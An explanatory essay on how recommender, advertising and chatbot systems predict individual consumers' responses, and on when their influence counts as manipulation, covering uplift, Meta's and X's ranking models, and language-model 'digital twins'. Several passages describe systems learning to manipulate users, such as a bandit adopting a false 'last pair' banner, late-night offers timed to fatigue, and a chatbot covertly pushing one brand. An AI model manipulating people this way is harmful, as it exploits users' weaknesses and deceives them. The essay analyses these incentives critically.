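# How algorithms predict and manipulate individual consumers, and what goals they can be said to pursue

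## What these systems do and when influence counts as manipulation

Software now chooses much of what people see when they shop, scroll or chat online. It estimates how a particular person will respond to an item, an advertisement, a price or a sentence, and picks the option that scores best on a measure chosen by a business. Engineers, economists, lawyers and philosophers disagree about when this stops being a useful service and becomes manipulation. They disagree partly about facts, such as how much these systems change what people buy, and partly about goals. A firm may want loyal customers but train its software to raise clicks, and the software's behaviour may not fit either goal very well.

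### One decision on a shopping app

Ana, an invented customer, opens a shopping app on a Sunday evening. The app already holds a record of her. *Digital Market Manipulation* (Calo, 2014) gives a deliberately conservative list of what a commercial website might collect: how often a customer has visited, which site she came from, which pages she looked at and for how long, what she bought or almost bought, where she was and what device she used. Firms can add data they buy from third parties.

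The app pulls a few hundred candidates from a large catalogue, and a model scores each one. Suppose three remain near the top. The model estimates a 4 per cent chance that Ana buys a pair of running shoes, 2 per cent for wireless headphones and 9 per cent for a pack of socks. The shop earns £12, £30 and £2 on them. Multiplying chance by profit gives 48p, 60p and 18p, so the headphones appear at the top of her screen, although she is less likely to buy them than either of the others. The score doesn't measure uplift, which is how much showing her the headphones changes the chance that she buys them, and she may have been about to buy them anyway. Ana taps on the headphones, reads two reviews and closes the app. The app logs the tap, the reading time and the fact that she bought nothing, and some days later the shop's engineers retrain the model on millions of such records, including hers.

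The system's *objective* is the number it maximizes, which in this example is expected profit. Other businesses use clicks, purchases or minutes watched. An objective is often a *proxy*, a measurable quantity that stands in for something logs don't record. The shop might like to know whether Ana was glad to have seen the headphones, but it only records that she tapped on them, which she can do out of interest, because the picture is flattering or by accident. The *policy* is the rule that uses Ana's record to choose what to show her. Here people wrote part of it (multiply chance by profit, then show the item with the highest result) and the model learned the rest from data.

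Ana's app is *myopic*, meaning it picks what scores best on this visit, and its training doesn't count what she does next month. In *reinforcement learning*, an algorithm tries actions, receives a reward after each, and adjusts the policy to raise the total reward over a whole sequence. Such a policy can learn to give up reward now for more later. For example, it might show Ana a loss-making bargain every Sunday evening if customers who get these bargains tend to start opening the app every Sunday, even if no engineer thought of this strategy. A myopic design is not a complete safeguard, however. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) point out in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* that when engineers keep retraining and adjusting a system on short-term numbers, this process may still push it towards whatever long-run strategies earn the company most.

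Three kinds of system make these decisions. *Recommenders* choose which product, video or post to show someone. *Advertising and offer systems* choose which advertisement, price, discount or reminder to send, and when to send it. A shopkeeper, by contrast, had to wait for the customer to walk in. *Conversational sellers* are chatbots built on language models that answer questions and recommend products in free text. They choose their wording, so they can adapt to what the customer has just typed, and their objective may come partly from training and partly from the firm's written instructions.

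### Four features of manipulation

A few small changes would make Ana's evening look sinister. Suppose the model has learned that she spends more when she is short of sleep, and the app holds back its most expensive offer until one in the morning. Or suppose the app shows a banner advertising the last pair of headphones when the warehouse has hundreds. Both cases fit a rough working definition of manipulation as influence that works by exploiting weaknesses in a person's decision-making, often without the person's knowledge. The exact definition is disputed. Carroll and colleagues sort the existing proposals by four features (incentive, intent, covertness and harm) and find problems with every one.

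In their sense, a system has an *incentive* to do something if doing it would raise the system's reward in training. One way to look for incentives is to draw a causal influence diagram, in which arrows run from the system's decisions, through the things those decisions affect, to the reward that training maximises. If a path from decision to reward runs through Ana's habits, the system has an incentive to change her habits. The reinforcement learner that offers Sunday bargains has such a path, unlike the myopic app. The app still gains from anything that sways her on the spot, such as the false banner.

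A system with an incentive to manipulate may never learn to act on it, because the data are too limited, the model too small or the training too short. A system can also manipulate without such an incentive. Carroll and colleagues give the extreme example of an untrained network with random settings, which could by chance behave in highly manipulative ways. They still regard incentives as crucial in practice, because they expect a significant share of learned manipulation to come from what training rewards, which designers can change.

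They count a system as having *intent* when one can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. The definition is meant to separate systematic patterns from accidents. It makes no claim about minds or moral status, and it doesn't relieve designers of responsibility. Shopping apps try things at random to gather data, and one such trial might show Ana the false banner, which misleads her, costs her money and raises the objective. Without an intent requirement, that single random trial would count as manipulation, which seems too broad. But requiring intent means that somebody has to measure it. The proposed tests depend on which outcomes the system predicted and how it valued them, and in many models, including language models, outsiders can't easily read that information. Philosophers and lawyers also disagree over whether manipulation requires intent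 at all.

*Covertness* is the degree to which a person is unaware of how a system is attempting to change their behaviour, beliefs or preferences. In *Online Manipulation*, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) treat covertness as central to manipulation, which they define as hidden influence. They imagine a martini lover who ought not to drink. Some friends parade fine martinis in front of the drinker, who gives in. The drinker could see what they were doing, so on this view they did not manipulate the drinker. Other friends know that the drinker worries about gaining weight, and quietly post articles about the calories in alcohol where the drinker is likely to see them. The drinker stays sober, which is the better decision by the drinker's own standards, but on this view these friends have manipulated the drinker.

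Guilt trips are the usual counterexample to the view that manipulation must be hidden, because the target often knows what is going on and gives way anyway. Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023), in *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, take such cases to show that covertness is a good but fallible proxy for manipulation. Susser and colleagues answer that a person who recognises a guilt trip either cannot resist it, which makes it coercion, or can resist it and has merely acted on a bad reason. This answer is consistent, but it leaves a good deal of influence outside the definition of manipulation. For example, Uber, the ride-hailing company, sent messages to drivers who were about to log off, such as telling them they were $10 short of an arbitrary earnings figure. Susser and colleagues agree that the messages exploit people's preoccupation with goals, but judge them not manipulative because drivers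 could see what the messages were doing and the company did not target them closely at individuals.

Software also poses the opposite difficulty, because nearly everything about it is hidden. Ana does not know how the app ranks products or what data it holds. If that ignorance were enough for manipulation, every recommender would manipulate every user. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein raised a similar worry when he asked whether a government that puts graphic warnings on cigarette packets must also explain the psychology that makes them work. Susser and colleagues reply that people get by on reliable assumptions, and that an influence is hidden when it defeats those assumptions. A smoker can guess roughly why the picture is there, but would guess wrong if the alcohol lobby had paid officials to drive people from smoking to drinking. By that standard, an ordinary row of suggestions is fair,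 but an offer timed to Ana's tiredness is not, because she would have no reason to suspect the timing.

A more recent paper, *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), which studies a tool that discloses manipulation to chatbot users, instead defines AI manipulation as covert steering towards an objective that is hidden from the user. This definition fits a chatbot that a firm presents as a neutral adviser but instructs to push one brand. It fits a shop less well, because every customer knows that a shop is trying to sell, and the method is usually the hidden part.

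Most people ultimately care about *harm*, and measuring it requires a comparison. Carroll and colleagues discuss one definition, under which an action harms a person if she would on balance have been better off without it. But without the recommender, Ana might be looking at random products, the newest ones, a rival's app or no app, and she would spend her money differently in each case. Comparing her with her earlier self doesn't solve the problem, because people change anyway, often for the better, as when a news recommender leaves a reader better informed.

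Some influence that looks manipulative is arguably beneficial. Making organ donation the default on a form, for example, greatly raises registrations, largely through inertia. A harm can also be too small to notice each time it occurs. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) gives the example of people who stay on a platform when they do not want to: in one evening they miss the chance to do the laundry, but over time they can spend years scrolling. Some researchers would drop harm from the definition and treat all intentional influence as manipulation. A program that orders maths exercises so that pupils learn more would then count as manipulative, although it is useful only because it changes what pupils believe.

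The four features are therefore more useful as a checklist for a given case than as a definition. The 1 a.m. offer is covert, the objective rewards it, and it does harm if Ana regrets the purchase. Whether there is intent depends on how the policy arrived at the rule. The closest real case is from 2017, when an Australian newspaper reported on a leaked Facebook strategy document about reaching teenagers when they felt stressed, anxious or useless. Susser and colleagues consider the practice, as the newspaper described it, undoubtedly manipulative. Facebook called the report misleading and denied that the feature was for targeting advertisements.

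### Persuasion, coercion and nudging

Susser and colleagues distinguish persuasion, coercion and manipulation using the example of a car dealership manager who wants her sales staff to work late. She can argue that shoppers stay out later on summer evenings, so late shifts bring more commission, or she can offer overtime pay. Both are *persuasion* in the narrow sense, because she openly gives the staff reasons and they decide. If she threatens their jobs, she is using *coercion*, which leaves them only one acceptable option but still able to understand their position. If she makes the same threat without the authority to sack anyone, she is using *manipulation*, because she influences them through a false belief. Manipulation can also work through true statements. Carroll and colleagues give the example of someone who tries to keep another person off a plane by telling them about real recent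 crashes.

Carroll and colleagues draw these boundaries by awareness and assent. They class influence that a person knows about as persuasion if the person meaningfully accepts it, and as coercion if not. This definition of coercion seems too loose. A customer who recognises a countdown clock as a trick, resents it and buys anyway has not accepted the influence, yet she could have closed the app. The dealership test, whether any other acceptable option remained, fits her case better. Software can still coerce in this stricter sense. For example, a search engine whose users depend on its results could omit some results to serve its own objective.

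A *nudge*, as Sunstein and the economist Richard Thaler define it, is a way of laying out choices that predictably changes behaviour without forbidding any option or changing the costs much. A cafeteria nudges its customers when it puts some dishes at eye level and others slightly out of reach. Susser and colleagues consider a nudge manipulative if it is hidden and exploits a weakness. A nutrition label isn't manipulative by this definition, because it is in plain view and exploits no weakness. Uber's maps of rider demand were manipulative, because they mixed current demand with predicted demand and so misled drivers about where fares were higher. A cafeteria has one layout for everybody, whereas an app can fit its layout to the weaknesses of a single customer.

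### From market manipulation to surveillance capitalism

Legal scholars described this kind of manipulation before shopping apps existed. *Taking Behavioralism Seriously* (Hanson and Kysar, 1999) argued that profit-seeking manufacturers would exploit the predictable errors in judgment that psychologists had found. It called this *market manipulation*, the use of cognitive biases to influence what consumers perceive and, through that, what they do. Earlier scholars had treated biases as fixed and argued over whether consumers overestimate or underestimate the dangers of products. Hanson and Kysar objected that sellers influence these errors through advertising, promotion and pricing, and will play on whichever biases make a product look safer. They argued that sellers can do this without understanding psychology, because competition leaves only the firms that profit from consumers' errors,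 "whether by design or not".

That reasoning applies almost unchanged to a model that engineers retrain on last week's sales, with high-scoring policies taking the place of surviving firms. But Hanson and Kysar were arguing from incentives, and they did not offer their examples as strong predictions of what manufacturers actually do. In a companion article, they turned to evidence from supermarkets, petrol stations and, above all, the cigarette industry.

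Fifteen years later Calo described market manipulation as "nudging for profit" and argued that computers had changed what it could do. Customers now shop through a device that somebody else designed, which keeps records, can look different to each of them and can reach them at any hour. Psychologists had found biases a few at a time by testing hypotheses, but a firm with millions of transactions can start from the data and search for them. Calo first suggested that the firm could model the rational choice in each situation and look for departures from it, but conceded that this was probably infeasible because what is rational differs between customers. It could instead spot when a customer departs from her usual behaviour in a way that profits the firm, record the circumstances and wait for them to recur. If people paid more for silver jewellery after a power cut, the firm could use that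 without knowing why. Much of this was a forecast, and Calo acknowledged that the gains to firms and the losses to consumers had so far been marginal, such as a slightly higher price or an impulse purchase.

*Surveillance Capitalism and the Challenge of Collective Action*, a 2019 essay by Shoshana Zuboff of Harvard, shifts the argument from shops to the trade in data. It describes an economy that lays claim to private experience and turns it into predictions of what people will do, which are then sold. In Zuboff's (2020) account, competing sellers needed a great deal of data, then more varied data, including people's voices and emotions, and eventually discovered that the most predictive data come from intervening to push behaviour towards "guaranteed outcomes". Such intervention makes a firm less dependent on skill at prediction, because it can bring about the behaviour it predicted.

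Carroll and colleagues note a technical counterpart to this claim, which is that a recommender can have an incentive to make its users more predictable because that helps keep them engaged. The two claims call for different evidence. Internal documents or sales pitches would bear on Zuboff's claim, which is about what firms set out to do. The technical claim is about what training rewards, so it could be true even at a company where nobody ever wanted to steer anyone.

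## How a system predicts one person's response

Ana's app estimated a 2 per cent chance that she would buy the headphones. This is a *response prediction*, the estimated probability that a person will click, buy or stay if the app shows them a particular item. Engineers write it as P(response | person, item, context), where the vertical bar means "given".

### From a record to a probability

The model starts from *features*, which are facts expressed as numbers. Some describe the person, such as her age and her last few hundred clicks. Others describe the item (its price, category and picture) or the moment (Sunday evening, on a phone, just after a search for running routes). Combinations of features matter too, since a high price might put Ana off on most evenings but not on the day after she gets paid.

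In logistic regression, one of the simplest models, each feature adds to or subtracts from a score z, and the formula 1/(1 + e^−z) turns the score into a probability. Suppose Ana's score for the headphones is −3.9, which gives 2 per cent, and the model adds 0.7 for anyone who looked at headphones earlier in the week. If Ana had done so, her score would be −3.2 and the prediction about 4 per cent. Large neural networks replace the sum with many layers of calculation, but they usually use the same formula at the end to turn a score into a probability.

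Training sets the 0.7 automatically, by adjusting the model until its predictions fit the app's logs. The usual penalty for a prediction p is −ln p if the person bought and −ln(1 − p) if she didn't. A prediction of 2 per cent gives a penalty of 0.02 when Ana doesn't buy and 3.9 when she does. Over many cases, the average penalty is lowest when the predictions match the true frequencies, so a model that overestimates people's interest gets a higher average penalty.

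This sort of accuracy applies to groups. If 2 in every 100 people with records like Ana's buy the headphones, then 2 per cent is the right prediction, although the shop knows very little about what Ana will do tonight. The prediction is still worth money because the shop makes the same choice millions of times. If it replaces items that have a 1 per cent chance of being bought with items that have a 2 per cent chance, it doubles its sales.

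### Learning about untried options

Logs only cover what the app has already shown. If the app never offered hiking boots to people like Ana under its old policy, the model's prediction of how she would respond to them is a guess. If the guess is too low, the app won't show her the boots, and no new data will correct the guess.

The standard remedy is to treat each choice as a *contextual bandit* problem, named after "one-armed bandit", an old term for a slot machine. A gambler facing a row of machines with unknown payouts has to divide the coins between the machine that has paid best so far and the ones with hardly any plays. In the contextual version, the gambler also gets some information before each pull about which machine is likely to pay. For a shop, the machines are the items it could show, and the information is the customer's features. The system records the customer's response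 only to the item it showed.

A crude rule is to show the best-scoring item 95 per cent of the time and a random candidate otherwise. Thompson sampling wastes fewer showings because it concentrates trials on items whose appeal is still uncertain. Suppose one pair of boots has sold 300 times in 10,000 showings and a new pair has sold once in 50. The rates so far are 3 and 2 per cent, but 50 showings are so few that the new pair's true rate could easily be 5 per cent. The algorithm randomly draws one plausible rate for each pair from the range the data allow, then shows the pair with the higher draw. At first, this is fairly often the new pair. If the new pair keeps failing to sell, its range narrows and the algorithm stops showing it.

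A careful shop also logs how likely it was to choose each item it showed. Engineers can then estimate how well a different policy for choosing items would have done, without running it, by giving more weight to responses that followed unlikely choices. For example, a response to an item that had a 1 in 20 chance of appearing counts twenty times.

A contextual bandit is myopic, like Ana's app, but it constantly runs small experiments on customers. If its options include several wordings for a banner or several hours for sending a reminder, it will learn which wording or hour sells most to which customers. This is close to the search for profitable lapses that Calo predicted.

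### Meta's advertising models

Meta predicts people's responses to advertisements on a very large scale. The central model in its advertising system is GEM, the Generative Ads Recommendation Model, which it trains on the content of advertisements and on what people do on Facebook and Instagram, including how they react to ordinary posts (Meta, 2025). Some of the model's inputs are fixed attributes, such as a user's age and location or an advertisement's format. Others are sequences, especially the user's history of clicks and views. Despite the word "generative", GEM is trained to predict clicks and conversions (actions the advertiser wants, such as purchases), according to Meta's *Training GEM at LLM Scale* (2026). These events are very rare among the billions of daily interactions, which is one reason the model needs so much data.

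Meta uses GEM mainly to train the hundreds of smaller models that serve users directly. It trains these models partly to reproduce GEM's predictions. Those predictions can be out of date by the time a smaller model learns from them, so an extra component corrects them using the latest recorded outcomes. Meta also keeps retraining the large models on new data.

The system has to rank thousands of advertisements within milliseconds, so it has no time to process a person's whole history. Meta's *From User Sequences to Scaling Laws* (2026) explains how the company splits the work between two models. An offline model processes thousands of a user's past events in advance and compresses them into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that summarises the person without reference to any particular advertisement. When the user opens the app, a faster online model combines this stored summary with recent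 activity and each candidate advertisement. The online model uses *attention*, a calculation that gives more weight to the past behaviour most relevant to the advertisement being scored. A search for tents last month would presumably count for more in scoring an advertisement for a sleeping bag than one for a bank account.

Histories that mix views, clicks and purchases gave better predictions than histories of a single type of action, even when that type was a strong signal by itself. Items that people view but don't click or buy are apparently informative too. Meta also found that prediction quality improves in proportion to the logarithm of computing power, with no sign yet of levelling off. By August 2026, GEM had trillions of parameters in its lookup tables and billions in the rest of the network.

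The commercial gains are smaller than readers might expect from those numbers. Meta says the sequence models and its other modelling changes have together produced cumulative increases of 6 per cent in conversions on Instagram, 3 per cent in conversions on Facebook and 3.5 per cent in clicks on Facebook advertisements. A few per cent is a lot of money for a company of this size. But these are changes in totals, so they don't measure how well the system predicts any one person's response.

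The social network X ranks its main feed in a similar way. Its engineers published the code in January 2026, and PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* reports that the ranking relies on predicted engagement instead of features that engineers design by hand. According to the documentation for xAI's *x-algorithm*, one model predicts the probability of several kinds of engagement with each post, and the post's score is a weighted combination of those probabilities. Someone has to choose the weights, which determine what the feed favours.

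### Why the likeliest buyer can be the wrong customer

Even a perfect response prediction can be a poor guide to whom a firm should contact, because some people will buy anyway. *Uplift* corrects for this:

uplift = P(buy | shown) − P(buy | not shown)

Suppose a shop earns a $20 margin on each sale and pays $0.50 to send a customer an offer. The expected gain from sending the offer is $20 times the customer's uplift, minus $0.50.

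| Customer | P(buy), not shown | P(buy), shown | Uplift | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.01 | −$0.30 |
| B | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.10 | $1.50 |
| C | 0.40 | 0.30 | −0.10 | −$2.50 |

Response prediction picks A, who is the most likely to buy after seeing the offer. But A would probably have bought without it, so the shop spends 50 cents to gain 20 cents. B is the least likely to buy after seeing the offer but is the only customer worth contacting. The offer makes C less likely to buy, which can happen if a reminder annoys people or prompts them to compare prices elsewhere. A shop that looked only at responses would contact all three, since even B's 15 per cent chance of a $20 margin is worth $3, and would end up $1.30 worse off than if it had contacted nobody.

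Uplift is much harder to estimate than response, because nobody can observe the same customer both seeing and not seeing the same offer. Ordinary logs make this worse. If a system shows the offer to 1,000 customers like A and not to 1,000 like B, its logs will show that 61 per cent of the people who saw the offer bought, against 5 per cent of those who didn't. The offer seems to have raised the purchase rate by 56 percentage points, but its real effect on the people who saw it was one point.

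Randomising who sees the offer removes this error. If a coin toss decides, each group contains about as many As as Bs, and purchase rates are 38 per cent with the offer and 32.5 per cent without. The difference of 5.5 points is the average of the offer's true effects on the two types, 1 point and 10 points. To identify the Bs, analysts then make the same comparison among customers with similar features, or train a model to do it. The random trials of a contextual bandit can supply the data if showing nothing is one of the options.

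To reliably detect a rise in purchases from 2.0 to 2.2 per cent, such an experiment would need roughly 80,000 customers in each group, and more if the shop wanted separate estimates for different kinds of customer. The shop can check its estimates only as averages over similar people, so it can never check the estimate for B alone.

Even if the shop has estimated B's uplift exactly, it can't tell from that number whether the offer informed B or caught B at a weak moment. B might have needed the product without knowing that it existed, and the offer told B about it. Or B might have been tired and worried about money at one in the morning, and a false countdown clock prompted the purchase. In both cases the probability of buying rises from 0.05 to 0.15, and the shop's expected gain is $1.50. To tell the two apart, the shop would need other evidence, such as what the offer claimed, whether B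 understood it, and whether B was still glad of the purchase a month later.

It therefore matters whether platforms have moved from predicting responses to predicting uplift. A system that optimises for responses often targets people like A, whom it barely influences, while one that optimises for uplift selects the people whose behaviour it can change. Many of those people may lack information, while others may be easy to exploit, and the uplift estimate does not distinguish between them.

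Meta now offers advertisers a setting for this, *incremental attribution*, which aims to count only the conversions that would not have happened without the advertisement. Propellernet's *Meta Quietly Rolls Out New Incremental Attribution Setting* describes it as an optional toggle for each set of advertisements, and BestMediaInfo's *Meta introduces advanced conversion tools for advertisers* reports its global rollout. According to Briefly's *Meta Shares More Info on its Incremental Attribution Tracking*, the choice of attribution model also affects who sees the advertisement. The standard setting instead credits conversions that follow a view, a click or a video play within a chosen period, so it could count A's purchase as a success.

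The toggle uses a model that learned from thousands of past campaigns, as AdExchanger's *Meta Hones Its AI-Based Campaign Steering For Brands That Share More Data* reports. It doesn't run a new experiment for each advertiser, which would require withholding the advertisement from some people. In its own measurement guidance, Meta (2026) ranks randomised experiments above statistical models for establishing cause and effect. An advertiser that relies on the toggle alone is therefore using a predicted uplift, which may be wrong if its customers differ from those in the earlier campaigns. Field experiments are needed to test whether either kind of targeting changes what people buy.

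### Simulated consumers

One attraction of using language models as stand-ins for consumers is that a simulated customer could see both versions of an offer, at almost no cost and without annoying a real customer like C. Some researchers build a *digital twin* by giving a language model a great deal of information about one real person and asking it to answer new questions as that person would.

Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Twin-2K-500*, built digital twins of 2,058 Americans who had each spent about two and a half hours answering 500 questions about their personality, abilities and preferences. The researchers withheld each person's answers to 17 tasks and asked the twins to predict them. In one task, people decided whether to buy each of 40 products at random prices. The score was the share of yes-or-no answers that matched, with partial credit for close answers to numerical questions.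 The twins scored 71.72 per cent. When the same people repeated the tasks about two weeks later, their new answers scored 81.72 per cent against their original ones.

The researchers divide the twins' accuracy by people's own consistency and get almost 88 per cent. This ratio overstates how well the twins predict, because random guessing already scores 59.17 per cent. The twins' score was a little over halfway between random guessing and a person's own consistency.

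That study also did not test how much of the score depended on knowing the individual. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. They invited people from the same sample to take part in 19 new studies with 164 measured outcomes, and compared the full twins with versions that received only 14 demographic facts or no personal information. Accuracy here measures how close each answer came to the real person's. The correlation measures how well the twins captured differences between people, with 0 meaning no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

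| What the model received | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Random answers, no model | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Demographic facts only | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |

Giving the model hundreds of a person's own answers, on top of details such as age, income and politics, barely improved its accuracy. It did help the model rank people, which is often what a seller cares about. If one person would answer 2 and another 4 on a seven-point scale, a model that predicts 3 and 5 is off by a point each time but still ranks them correctly. The correlation between predicted and actual answers was still weak, at about 0.2. Peng and colleagues also tried newer models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and found no clear improvement over GPT-4.1, which they used for their main results.

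Twins based on long interviews do better. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026), a study of twins built from existing survey panels, reports in its review of earlier work that interview-based twins scored 0.83 on a large American social survey, relative to people's own consistency, compared with 0.74 for demographics alone. They scored only 0.66 on economic games. Peng and colleagues point out that the interview data are not public, so outsiders can't check how far the interviews had already covered the test questions.

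Twins also tend to choose more sensibly than the people they simulate. In the *Twin-2K-500* study, about 45 per cent of people refused a hypothetical vaccine that carried a 5 per cent risk of death but protected them from a 10 per cent risk, while only 4 per cent of twins did. Peng and colleagues' twins did not show two biases that matter to sellers: the attraction effect, in which adding a clearly worse option makes a similar one look better, and the compromise effect, in which people tend to choose the middle option. Twins did show a strong preference for the default choice in a classic experiment, but not in a new one, probably because the model's training data included descriptions of the classic experiment. A firm or regulator that tested sales tactics on such twins could badly misjudge which tactics exploit real customers.

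*Can LLM Agents Simulate Multi-Turn Human Behavior?* (Lu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) provides a more direct test, using 31,865 real shopping sessions from 3,526 Amazon customers who had agreed to data collection. At each step, a model was given the current page and everything the customer had done so far, and had to predict the exact next action, including the search words or the product. The best model working from instructions alone, DeepSeek-R1, was right 11.86 per cent of the time. A much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, reached 17.26 per cent after training on other sessions, to which the researchers had added reasons for each action generated by a language model.

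They also tested whether models could predict if a session would end in a purchase. Only about 14 per cent of sessions did, so a model that always predicted "no purchase" would usually be right. The researchers therefore used the F1 score, which combines the share of predicted purchases that happened with the share of actual purchases that the model predicted. DeepSeek-R1 scored 20 per cent and the trained Qwen model 34 per cent. If the test sessions had the same mix as the whole data set, always predicting a purchase would have scored about 24 per cent, more than DeepSeek-R1.

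The untrained models bought too often and rarely gave up. Real customers revised their searches, for instance from "disney gift" to "disney gift card", and often closed the window. Lu and colleagues suspect that the models poorly imitate people who are only browsing because developers train models to complete tasks. The models also received a simplified text version of each page, without the pictures.

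Scores depend heavily on the data. On *OPeRA* (2025), a smaller collection of sessions in which shoppers also described themselves and explained some of their actions, the trained Qwen model got 35 per cent of actions exactly right and had an F1 score of 76 per cent. *Shop-R1* (2025) used reinforcement learning to train a model to imitate shoppers. It reports that the model got 27.72 per cent of actions exactly right, but 14.74 per cent when it saw only the latest page in full. All of these models are now old, and current ones may do better. But a small model with behavioural data outperformed much larger ones without it, which suggests that a shop's own logs are more useful for predicting what shoppers do than general knowledge about people.

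Predicting whether someone buys can also be much easier than predicting what they buy. In *LLM Agent Meets Agentic AI*, Sun, Lu and colleagues (2025) asked 40 people to complete two shopping tasks with Rufus, Amazon's shopping chatbot, then gave the same tasks to a digital twin of each person. The twins matched the decision to buy or not with an F1 score of 0.9, though people given a shopping task probably tend to finish it. Only about 2 per cent of the pairs chose the same product.

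The most ambitious model of this kind is Centaur, described in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025). Binz, Akata and colleagues made it by training Meta's Llama 3.1 70B on more than ten million choices by some 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments, then tested it on participants left out of the training data. Its average penalty, on the same logarithmic scale as before, was 0.44, compared with 0.58 for the original Llama and 0.56 for specialised psychological models. Centaur therefore typically gave about 64 per cent probability to the choice a person actually made, compared with about 56 per cent for Llama and 57 per cent for the specialised models. Centaur also did better than Llama on kinds of experiment missing from its training.

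These were laboratory tasks in which people repeatedly choose between a few options, and the advantage did not carry over to consumers' survey answers. When Peng and colleagues built their twins on Centaur, the twins did worse than those built on GPT-4.1, possibly because Centaur is built on an older model or because of the format of the questions. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that Centaur models behaviour without proposing any mechanism of thought, and would probably fit any data with enough statistical regularity. A seller earns the same money from a correct forecast with or without an explanation, but we need the explanation to tell whether the offer informed B or exploited B.

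## How a marketing objective comes to reward manipulation

The owners of Ana's shop want it to make a profit for years to come. The app can't use that goal to rank headphones against socks on a Sunday evening, because nobody will know for years which choice was more profitable. So the firm moves in steps from long-term profit to a measure it can count the same evening.

### From profit to a ranking score

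Managers pick a target they can review every quarter, such as sales or retention (the share of customers who come back). Engineers need outcomes that the logs record quickly and in large numbers, so they train models to predict purchases, clicks or minutes watched. Finally, someone combines the predictions into one score for each item. Each step discards information. For example, sales include purchases that people regret, and retention includes customers who stay because cancelling is a nuisance.

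Social media companies go through the same steps. They want to keep users entertained so that they see more advertisements, but as *Designing social media content recommendation algorithms for societal good* (2025) points out, this aim is too general to settle which post to show a particular person at a particular moment. The usual solution is a weighted sum like the one in X's feed, with a weight w for each predicted response:

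score = w₁ × P(like) + w₂ × P(reply) + w₃ × P(share) + … − w₄ × P(block)

In April 2023 Twitter, now X, used ten kinds of engagement in such a formula, including replying, retweeting and spending at least two minutes on a tweet, according to *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025). X's newer formula also subtracts points for predicted blocks, mutes and reports. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* (2026), a commentary on the published code, gives a weight of 0.5 for a like and 0.004 for each second spent on a post. On those figures, 125 seconds on a post counts as much as a like that is certain to happen, although X adjusts the total in several ways before ranking the posts.

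The weights can affect a post's ranking more than the predictions do. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) note in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* that X has weighted a predicted reply up to 27 times as heavily as a predicted like. Suppose a like counts as 1 and a reply as 27, and the feed is ranking two invented posts. A friend's wedding photo has a 10 per cent chance of a like and a 0.2 per cent chance of a reply, so it scores 0.10 + 0.054, or about 0.15. An insulting post about the reader's political party has a 2 per cent chance of a like and a 1 per cent chance of a reply, so it scores 0.02 + 0.27 = 0.29 and ranks above the photo. This can happen without anyone at the company favouring insults, as long as someone decides that replies are valuable, presumably because people who are talking to each other tend to stay.

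Advertising adds a bid to the calculation. Power Digital, a marketing agency, gives the score in Meta's auction as

total value = bid × estimated action rate + relevance and quality

The estimated action rate is a prediction of how likely a person is to do what the advertiser wants, such as make a purchase. Marin Software's *How to Structure for Scale on Facebook* describes the quality term as an estimate from several sources, including feedback from people who view or hide the advertisement. Google likewise ranks display advertisements by bid, campaign goals and a quality score, according to its *About the Display Network ad auction*. The advertising trainer Jon Loomer (2025) explains that if money alone decided the auction, advertisers with terrible advertisements and large budgets would dominate.

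An advertisement for a useless product can win the auction unless the quality term counts heavily against it. Suppose two advertisers want to reach a man with a sore knee. One sells an exercise course, earns £10 on each sale and has a 2 per cent chance of selling it to him. The other sells a useless supplement that costs pennies to make. It earns £30 on each sale and has a 1.5 per cent chance. If each bids all it would earn from a sale, the course scores 20p and the supplement 45p. The supplement wins unless its quality term is more than 25p worse than the course's. But a man who believes the supplement works has no reason to hide the advertisement, so feedback of this kind should detect annoying advertisements more reliably than convincing false ones.

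### Why misleading items rise to the top

Suppose an item's score is the sum of its real value to the customer and some extra appeal unrelated to that value, such as a flattering photograph or a false countdown clock. Either can raise the score, so the items at the very top usually have a good deal of both, and on average their real value is lower than their scores. This is a form of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure becomes less reliable once people use it as a target.

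The damage depends on how much the extra appeal varies and whether it is correlated with real value. The table below shows an invented catalogue of 1,000 items whose value and appeal both follow a bell curve. The right-hand column gives the expected real value of the top-scoring item, in standard deviations (a measure of spread) above the average item.

| Extra appeal | Real value of the top-scoring item |
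|---|---|
| None | 3.2 |
| Varies as much as value, unrelated to it | 2.3 |
| Varies twice as much, unrelated to value | 1.4 |
| Varies twice as much, tends to be higher for worse items (correlation −0.6) | −0.4 |

Ranking by an imperfect proxy still helps customers in the middle two rows, because the top-ranked item is well above average. In the last row, customers would do better with an item picked at random. Sellers can push a market towards that row. They may pay for flattering photographs by spending less on the product, and a hotel that hides a cleaning fee until checkout can show a lower price than an honest rival.

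More data will correct a score that was high only by luck. But if a pair of boots scored well because the photograph hides a flaw, showing the photograph more often will confirm that it sells boots, and a better model will predict more accurately which people it will mislead.

A myopic system, which considers only immediate results, can learn to manipulate customers as readily as one that plans ahead. Suppose a contextual bandit tests ten wordings for the headphones banner and counts sales within the hour. An accurate description sells to 2 per cent of viewers, and a false claim that only one pair is left sells to 3 per cent. The algorithm will settle on the false claim without estimating what customers believe or how many pairs the warehouse holds, because its calculation includes only wordings and sales.

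Ranking also changes the content being ranked, because sellers notice which photographs and phrases do well and produce more of them. Milli and colleagues raise the same possibility for tweets, and warn that comparing two rankings at one point in time does not detect this effect.

### A platform that wants its users to be happy

Profit is not the only cause of this. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) considers a platform whose only goal is to make its users happy, but which can observe only what they do.

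They compare this to a party host who sees that a guest has emptied a bowl of potato chips. The host may conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, while the guest is hoping someone will take it away. If the bowl had held salad, the guest would probably welcome a refill, but the host can't tell the difference by looking at empty bowls.

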